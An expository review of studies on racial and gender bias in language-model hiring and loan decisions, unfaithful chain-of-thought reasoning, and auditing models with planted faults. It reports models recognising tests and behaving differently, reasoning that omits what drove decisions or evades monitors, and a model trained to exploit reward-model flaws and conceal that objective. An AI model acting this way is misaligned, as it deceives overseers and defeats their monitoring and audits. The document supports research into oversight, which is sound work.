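Later studies of interview decisions mostly find bias in the same direction, but with smaller gaps. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés. When a model's reasoning mostly left out race or gender, the model favoured Black or female applicants by about 3 to 5 points. In many other cases, the reasoning mentioned race or gender, sometimes only to dismiss it.

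Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Their prompts named the employer but included no description of its culture and no instruction against bias. The models answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a name suggesting race. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was:

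(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 points in favour of White applicants

This is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human recruiters in a 2022 experiment with 108 large American companies. Nine of the thirteen newer models favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no clear racial gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, though only one of their fourteen models dates from before 2024.

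### What post-training adds

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues speculated that the bias came from post-training, the further training that makes a base model helpful and safe. Models might generalise too far from examples meant to counter racism and sexism, or the people rating answers might have unrepresentative preferences.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found evidence that post-training is responsible. They gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations, with race, gender and disability stated outright. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others, a bias that Karvonen and Marks did not test for.

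Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of post-training by comparing ten models with the same models before post-training. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the earlier versions barely responded to anything in a candidate's profile. Post-training also increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%, so relative to qualifications, race and gender gained only a little influence and disability lost some.

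Models also differ before post-training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) used regressions to estimate the effect of being Black on a hiring decision. Among base models, the effect ranged from −0.07 in Gemma 3 to 0.04 in GLM 4. The pooled estimate was −0.003, and post-training added 0.015 to it. Wang and colleagues found a shift in the same direction.

### Salaries, rankings and real applicants

The same kind of test can give the opposite result for gender when the model makes a different decision. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But besides the applicant's name, title and pronouns, the versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones.

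The researchers tested the effect of gendered wording separately from that of name, title and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four models. They ran each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert, for eight cases in total. Wording associated with men raised the pay estimate in all eight. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. An employer could therefore use one model that favors women for interviews but gives them lower pay estimates, though no study here tested the same model on both decisions with the same résumés.

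Some recruiting systems rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that different embedding models favoured different groups. The largest group among the top résumés was most often White women with one Cohere model and White men with one Mistral model. When the researchers changed the name on a top-five résumé to suggest a different race or gender, the résumé dropped out of the top five 46% of the time.

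Race and gender may not be the only cause of that figure, because rankings sometimes moved about as much when the researchers swapped one White woman's name for another or introduced a few typing errors. A changed decision on one résumé is weak evidence of discrimination, since the model may be reacting to any change. For some of Claude 4 Sonnet's 63 résumés, the decision may likewise have changed for reasons unrelated to race or gender. The overall gap is better evidence, because random changes should help both groups about equally.

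A paired test also can't predict how many people from each group an employer will select, because real applicants don't have identical résumés. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) scored about 10,000 real pairs of applicants and jobs after removing names and other personal details. They then divided the lowest group's rate of high scores by the highest group's. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The general-purpose language models' ratios for race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. GPT-4o gave high scores to 65.9% of Black applicants, 68.5% of White applicants and 76.6% of Asian applicants.

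GPT-4o favoured Black applicants in Karvonen and Marks's paired tests, which is compatible with the result from Anzenberg and colleagues. A model can prefer a Black applicant to an identical White one and still select a smaller share of Black applicants if the two groups' résumés differ on average in education, experience or anything else the model rewards. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells recruiting software, so their comparison of these models with the company's own product, whose ratio for race was 0.96, is not independent. But their study measures the share of applicants selected from each group, which paired tests cannot measure.

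### When a model recognises the test

The models Karvonen and Marks studied looked fair in simple tests and biased in more realistic ones. Alignment evaluators worry about a similar failure. They often place a model in an invented situation where it could do something harmful, and observe what it does. If the model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

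The problem became prominent in late 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained in the model's system card (its accompanying technical report), quoted by Willison (2025), that Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was in a test. Anthropic expected that it had also recognised the test in many cases without writing so.

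The most direct measure is to count such remarks in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader category, verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI has another model read the chain of thought and flag these passages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly higher verbalized evaluation awareness than in earlier models.

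These counts leave out cases where a model recognizes a test but does not write that down. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness is significant and "not always verbalized". The hiring results make this easy to believe, since race changed those models' decisions without appearing in their reasoning. A low count therefore cannot show that a model mistook a test for real use. OpenAI similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

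Comparing a simple test with a realistic one does not rely on what the model writes. For Mistral, the difference was 9 points (11 − 2). But the comparison does not show why the behaviour changed. Mistral may have treated the short prompts as a test of bias, but the company's text may also have changed how it interpreted the employer's requirements, and the longer prompts made it more selective. Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether their models recognised the simple prompts as tests. An auditor could find out whether recognition matters by keeping the résumé, the company and the acceptance rate the same and varying only the signs that the model is being tested.

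Another approach is to look for bias inside the model before it affects decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks used attribution patching on simple prompts where the models seemed fair, ranking the sparse autoencoder features by how much they affected the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race or gender features near the top of the ranking tended to show more bias in realistic prompts. However, the researchers had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, so the pattern could be a coincidence. When they tried to predict which instructions against bias would fail, the results were inconsistent.

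## Decisions whose stated reasons leave out the cause

A language model can write a reason for every decision it makes, but that reason may leave out what caused the decision. Fairness and alignment researchers both study this problem, though they want explanations for different purposes.

Fairness researchers mainly want explanations that help the person affected. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) includes among the aims of explanations letting people contest a decision or find out what they could change to get a better one. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that her debts are too high for her income. She can show that the bank has the wrong figures, or pay off a loan and apply again. If her religion was the deciding factor, neither will help, and she won't know that she has grounds for a complaint.

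Alignment researchers mainly want a record that reveals bad reasoning before it does harm. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a monitor, either a person or another model, that reads the chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, deception or reliance on particular information in the prompt. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scores a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored highly. But the bank's explanation could score well too, since a reader could follow it and reach the same rejection from the debts alone. Emmons and colleagues intend their scores to complement, not replace, tests with deliberately evasive models.

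An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires a faithful explanation to have sound steps, a conclusion that depends on them, and a full account of the relevant causes. The bank's explanation fails the last requirement. Many researchers assume faithfulness without testing it. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated those chains as a way to interpret the model.

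### Scoring each input

Before language models wrote out their reasoning, researchers often explained decisions by feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the decision. Two popular methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as the same loan application with a lower income or no savings, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the features to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies most like the original, and uses the features' weights as the explanation.

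SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from typical values, replaces them with the applicant's real values one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes to the output. Suppose a model approves only applicants who have both a high income and large savings, and the typical applicant has neither. Whichever of the two is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a score of ½. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the average.

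These scores show which inputs moved the output, but Deck and colleagues argue that they reveal little about fairness, even when they highlight gender or race. Other inputs are often correlated with sensitive attributes and can stand in for them, and whether it is wrong to use an attribute depends on the decision. For the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, race would have had no score, and high scores for past spending would have looked reasonable. Even a method that found every planted fault in a test would not show whether cost was the right thing to predict.

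### Hints and stereotypes

A model's written reasoning gives grounds for its decision in words, which a list of scores does not, but it can leave out what caused the decision. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding cues to multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the right answer to every example in the prompt was in the same position. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often followed the cue to a wrong answer and wrote a plausible argument for it that did not mention the cue. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

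The same paper tested for social stereotypes by asking models which of two people, such as a Black man and a White man, had probably done something wrong, and giving a weak clue about each. The researchers then swapped the clues. A model that relied on the clues should have changed its answer, but the models often chose the person who fitted the stereotype both times, citing whichever clue supported that choice.

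Both models are now obsolete, and neither was trained in long reasoning, but later models that were trained in it have the same problem. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic gave hints to two reasoning models and counted only the cases where the model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions.

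Models can also contradict themselves without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, with a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model failed to mention hints about three quarters of the time, so a model's faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows what influence the test used.

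### Searching for factors that the reasoning omits

All these tests start with a cause that the researchers already suspect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for causes. They tested seven models on three decisions: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The hiring task used 1,336 pairings of a real résumé with a job description, and the other two used 2,500 and 1,500 synthetic applications. The method needs only black-box access and has five steps:

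1. Group similar applications and pick 30 that cover the range. Another model, OpenAI's o3, reads these and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
2. Rewrite each application in two versions, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or reverses it. A checking model discards factors whose rewrites change too much else.
3. Ask the tested model to reason about each version and decide. If the two decisions differ, the pair counts as a flip.
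4. Have another model read the reasoning in the flips, and drop the factor if more than 30% of them cite it.
5. Test whether the flips go one way more often than chance would explain.

In the second step, the checker rejected 167 of the 260 factors that o3 had proposed for hiring. To save money, the pipeline also drops any factor cited in more than 30% of the tested model's answers to the original applications.

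The fourth step does not count repeating a fact from the application as citing it, but does count calling the fact irrelevant. GPT-5-mini makes this judgement, and it agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. When they disagreed, GPT-5-mini had usually counted a citation that the annotators had not, so its errors mostly cause the pipeline to miss biases.

### Counting the flips

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every application that gets the same decision in both versions. Let b be the number of flips in which the factor helped the applicant, and c the number in which it hurt:

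statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a factor produces 60 flips one way and 30 the other. If it had no effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With 90 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. The observed difference is 30, which is 3.2 standard deviations. The statistic is the square of that figure:

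(60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A result this large would occur by chance with a probability (p) of about 0.0016.

That is strong evidence if only one factor is tested, but testing many factors will produce some impressive results by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors tested, so each factor needs stronger evidence as that number grows. With 30 factors, the threshold is 0.05/30 = 0.00167, and the example passes. With 40 factors, it is 0.00125, and the same 90 flips fail. In the hiring runs, between 67 and 82 factors per model reached this stage.

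The pipeline saves queries by testing in stages, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number each time. Repeated testing makes false positives more likely, so the early stages require stronger evidence. With a quarter of the data, the threshold for the statistic is four times its final value. The pipeline also stops testing factors that have almost no chance of reaching the threshold. Together these rules save about a third of the queries.

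If the 90 flips came from 1,500 applications, the factor would raise the acceptance rate by 30/1,500, or 2 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues report effects on this scale, but a third of their 95% confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict McNemar's test. This is probably because they calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate groups of applicants. In the example, if the model accepts about half of all applicants, that method gives an interval of roughly −1.6 to 5.6 points, while a method that uses the pairing gives 0.8 to 3.2. The reported intervals are therefore too wide, and McNemar's test is the better guide to whether an effect exists.

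### What the search found

The pipeline flagged 52 biases across the seven models, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points. Many of these overlap because, for example, the pipeline ran separate gender tests that changed pronouns, changed first names or added "male" before a job title. In loans and admissions, as in the hiring tests, every flagged gender bias favoured women, and every flagged bias about race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group.

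In one loan test, the two versions of each application differed in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed between versions. In a typical pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and a minor concern in the other.

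In another pair of loan applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564, and Claude's stated reason changed with his ethnicity. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude rejected it, citing possible fraud because the income was suspiciously high for a janitor. When it described him as African American, Claude approved the loan, citing his strong income. A bank employee who read either explanation alone would have found it sensible. Across 1,490 such pairs, Claude approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the pairs where the decision changed.

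The search also found factors that earlier audits of these tasks had not listed. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications in formal language, and three models favoured correct English over English with frequent mistakes. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job did not require Spanish.

These new factors are harder to interpret than a change of name. In the published example of formal language, the casual applicant wants money for "a nice vacation", while the formal one wants a holiday for the whole family, so the loan's purpose changed along with the tone. In the Spanish example, the rewrite added experience translating documents as well as fluency. "Bilingualism" appeared as a strength in QwQ's reasoning, so this flip is among the 11.8% in which the factor appeared there.

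Speaking Spanish is a skill, but it can also suggest ethnicity. To separate the two, Arcuschin and colleagues tested four languages on 200 résumés each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points in all four models, while French added at most 2.0 and German at most 1.0. This is only weak evidence that the models responded to ethnicity. Mandarin added between 0 and 5.5 points, none of the effects survived the correction for multiple tests, and QwQ was not one of the four models.

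The list of 52 biases leaves out some much larger effects because the models cited them in their reasoning. In one hiring test, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, but the models cited it 79% of the time. Living near the job raised the rate by 20 points, and the models always cited it. The list therefore contains the biases that a reader of the reasoning would miss, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most to applicants.

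The rule about dismissals creates a different gap, because the pipeline counts a factor as cited even when the model calls it irrelevant. A model that named an applicant's ethnicity, dismissed it and still let it decide the case would escape detection. Grok 4.1 Fast mentions demographics far more than the other models do. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan decisions it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. A monitor might find such a remark useful as a warning, but if the background did affect the decision, the remark would mislead the applicant into thinking it hadn't.

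Training a model to reason did not make it disclose these ordinary biases more often. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct come from the same base model, but only QwQ was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. On the loan task, the pipeline discarded 97.0% of QwQ's statistically significant factors and 97.2% of Qwen2.5's because the models cited them in their reasoning. The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models can be large when the prompt contains a planted hint. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. A hint that stands out in the prompt may be easier for a model to report than a preference it learned in training.

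### How often an honest model would cite the factor

The 30% limit is hard to interpret because some decisions flip at random, as in the résumé audits, and an accurate explanation of those decisions would not include the factor. *Learning to Be Monitored* raises the same difficulty for tests with hints, since a model might have reached the hinted answer without the hint.

Random flips should roughly cancel out, so in the example with 60 and 30 flips, 30 in each direction could be random. The factor must have caused the other 30, a third of the total. A model that cited the factor every time it mattered might therefore cite it in only a third of the flips. With 260 flips one way and 190 the other, the factor would still pass the test for 30 factors, but the share would be 70/450, or 16%. An honest model could then be listed as having hidden biases.

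This does not account for the main results. The effect size, number of pairs and p-value for Claude's ethnicity preference imply about 150 flips, roughly 120 in favour of minority applicants and 30 against. Ethnicity must then have caused at least 60% of the flips, far more than the 1.7% in which the reasoning cited it. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured female university applicants by 4.3 points. Gender must have caused at least about 27% of its flips, and the reasoning cited it in 10.9%.

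### When a model needs its written reasoning

Many alignment researchers accept these findings but doubt that they apply to the behaviour they fear most. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier tests used tasks a model could do without writing anything down. The model may have settled on an answer internally and then written a justification for it. If a task is too hard for that, the model has to use the chain of thought as working memory, which a monitor can read. Planning sabotage, for example, probably takes many steps.

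The evaluation group METR tested whether models' written reasoning reveals the clues they use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR gave models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues contained the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less when it had to respond immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three where the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked it out. A monitor that could not see the clues detected their use 99.3% of the time and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue.

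Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints that their stated reasons left out, but this hardly ever happened with hints that required computation.

METR's result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. In one example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims to have learned in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the model's reasoning includes every step from the clue to the answer. Under a stricter definition that requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The looser definition makes sense for a monitor, which only needs to detect that something is wrong, but it would not satisfy an applicant who wanted to know the real reason for a rejection.

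The models also usually did not use the clues until METR wrote an unusual prompt that made them do so. That prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues, although the results persisted despite modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models with irrelevant details that might sway a decision, such as a passing remark that an airline had treated its workers badly. In everyday choices, a monitor that was given the detail to look for detected its influence in only 16% of the decisions that changed. When the user told the model to act on the detail and conceal it, detection rose to 62%, because the model tended to repeat the instruction in its reasoning. Testing with models that are told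 to hide something may therefore make monitoring look more reliable than it is.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland then made the reasoning necessary by splitting the fact about the airline into a chain: the airline operates under another company's licence, that company hires a contractor, and the contractor withheld overtime pay. The model had to find and connect these facts, which were scattered through the prompt. For the details they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. This supports the argument that necessary reasoning is easier to monitor, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed decisions. In coding tasks, it already caught 93% of the changes without splitting any facts.

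They also repeated Turpin and colleagues' test in which the right answer always appears in the same position. The questions were hard enough that written reasoning helped greatly, yet across six of the seven models, the monitor detected the pattern's influence in an average of only 5% of changed answers. For the seventh, Grok 3 Mini, the figure was 75%. A model may need to reason at length about a question but not about the position of the answer.

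Well-meant instructions can make the problem worse. Telling the models to focus on practical factors such as price and convenience cut detection in everyday choices from 16% to 5%, but the irrelevant details still changed almost as many decisions. In hiring, a similar instruction cut detection from 46% to 9% in cases where an irrelevant detail still shifted the rating. An employer who adds such an instruction could remove the signs of a bias from the reasoning while the bias still affects ratings.

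### Influence that passes through the reasoning

The most direct evidence against the argument comes from Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses, using patient records with up to 22 facts such as age, sex and laboratory results. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. Then they deleted one fact at a time and measured how the model's accuracy changed, sampling its reasoning 1,000 times for each estimate.

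Their measure deals with the problem of decisions that would have been the same anyway. Let p₁ be the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. The fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right 50% of the time when told the patient's sex and 40% of the time when not, R is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 20%. Faithful reasoning should cite sex as a factor in at least 20% of the correct answers. In the experiment, R averaged 19% for sex and 24% for a note about the hormone thyroxine, but the reasoning almost never cited either.

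The model may have reasoned in writing about the laboratory results and considered the patient's sex only when it answered. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, added the sex to the record, and made the model answer immediately. This measures the direct effect in Pearl's sense, with the written reasoning as the mediator. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence therefore passed through the written reasoning, which changed with the sex or the note even though neither appeared in it as a reason.

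The result has limits. The largest model Bürger and colleagues tested had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models probably have. A patient's sex can also be a legitimate part of a diagnosis, so leaving it out of the stated reasons does not show unfair treatment. The measure assumes that any fact with a consistent, noticeable effect is important enough to mention.

The results are consistent if disclosure depends on whether the influence itself, and not only the task, takes many steps to work out. The model had to decode METR's complex clues before it could use them, so the decoding appeared in the text. A patient's sex or a loan applicant's religion needs no decoding and can change how much weight a model gives to other facts. That would explain why Anthropic found reasoning less faithful on harder questions, since its hints stayed simple. Bürger and colleagues suggest that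 monitoring will become reliable when a model must spend enough consecutive steps on the factor itself. Elaborate sabotage might require that many steps, but ordinary discrimination usually would not.

The number of steps needed to make a model write out its reasoning also depends on the model. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiment, a chain of six steps was enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15 because they could connect shorter chains without writing anything down.

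## Testing the auditors with faults planted on purpose

When a monitor reads a model's reasoning and finds no sign of bias, the model may be fair or the monitor may have missed something. Every kind of audit has this problem. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by auditing both a model with a planted fault and a sound model, to measure how often the method finds the fault and how often it raises a false alarm.

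Both rates affect how much a clean result is worth. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is as likely to be faulty as sound, and uses a method that raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. If the method finds 90% of faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 10%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

If the method finds only 20% of faults, the probability falls only to 47%, and the audit was hardly worth doing.

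### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Some of the earliest tests of this kind concerned explanation methods. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied feature attribution for images, which scores each part of an image and displays the scores on a map. They placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. The classifier got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

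Most of the maps revealed the model's reliance on the background. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods, including LIME and SHAP, with the map they would expect from a model that looks only at the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. They also compared the maps with a stricter standard, a map that marks all of the background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored 0.44 to 0.70 on this comparison, and the other two scored below 0.08.

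The people who used the maps were less successful. In a second experiment, 54 participants acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions and one of three kinds of map, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a sound model, the median ratings with the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3, so the third kind of map produced the same median for both models. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but many still did not reject the model.

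They did firmly reject a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they judged it mainly by its predictions, not by the maps. Fairness auditors often can't do this, because a wrongly rejected loan application is harder to spot than a poodle labelled as a beagle.

### When the auditor does not know the signal

In the bird experiment, the researchers knew which part of the map to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the auditor does not know. They planted three spurious signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, for the task of estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they added the tag to the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

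To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many it then reclassified into the class linked with that signal. They called a model faulty if it reclassified more than 85% of the images, and sound if it reclassified fewer than 10% for every signal.

The table gives results for the simplest kind of attribution map and the hospital tag. Each figure measures the similarity between two maps, on the same scale as before.

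| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The second row shows a serious false-alarm problem. The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and on the dog photographs they highlighted it slightly more strongly. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would learn little about whether the model used it.

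The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor to the problem. Their figures support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the two models' maps did differ. But an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the model to compare, and a difference between maps of untagged images would not point to a tag. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

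They also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how far a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes". It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers named them, but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

The researchers ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned only one of two groups about possible unintended signals. The participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

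| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the model. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals.

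A fairness auditor who checks for race or gender is like the participants who received a warning. But the auditor may not have thought of every input that can stand in for race, and clues to race may be spread across many inputs, more like the blur than the tag.

If the auditor suspects a particular signal, a paired test is a better way to check it than an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues used one when they added the tag and watched the prediction change. Explanations would be most useful for suggesting signals that nobody had thought of, but they performed worst at that.

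### A model trained to hide its goal

Alignment auditors usually have no list of attributes to check. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether auditors could still find a fault. In a blind auditing game, four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

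Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original researchers planted the objective and how they rebuilt it in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. ("Model organism" is the usual name in alignment research for a model with a planted fault.) The training had three parts:

1. The model read invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour answers that recommend films, for example, or that write whole numbers with decimal places.
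2. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases. The researchers left a few out, to see whether the model would exploit those too.
3. The model learned to conceal its objective when questioned.

The rebuilt model also exploited the biases left out of the second part, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not only a list of habits.

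Three of the four teams found the objective in the original game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams used several techniques, including inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. Other techniques relied on the model having learned to hide the objective only when speaking as an assistant. When an auditor made it write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it had to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person.

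Both of these tricks failed on the rebuilt model once it had learned concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor might not have understood it. The researchers did not run a new game to test this. Two attempts to plant the same objective produced models vulnerable to different techniques, so ranking techniques from a single game is risky.

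### Replacing the human auditors

Expert auditors are scarce, and a human team can't play the same game twice because it knows the answer after the first time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced language-model agents that can repeat a game as often as needed. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The agents needed both the interpretability tools and the training-data search to win.

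A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic used the hidden-objective game both to develop and to test the first agent, so that agent's results in the game may be too optimistic.

*AuditBench* extended this work to 56 models. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or through conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives four models for each behaviour.

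The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and the table shows how often it succeeded when it also had one other tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Make the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Make the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
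| Write the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
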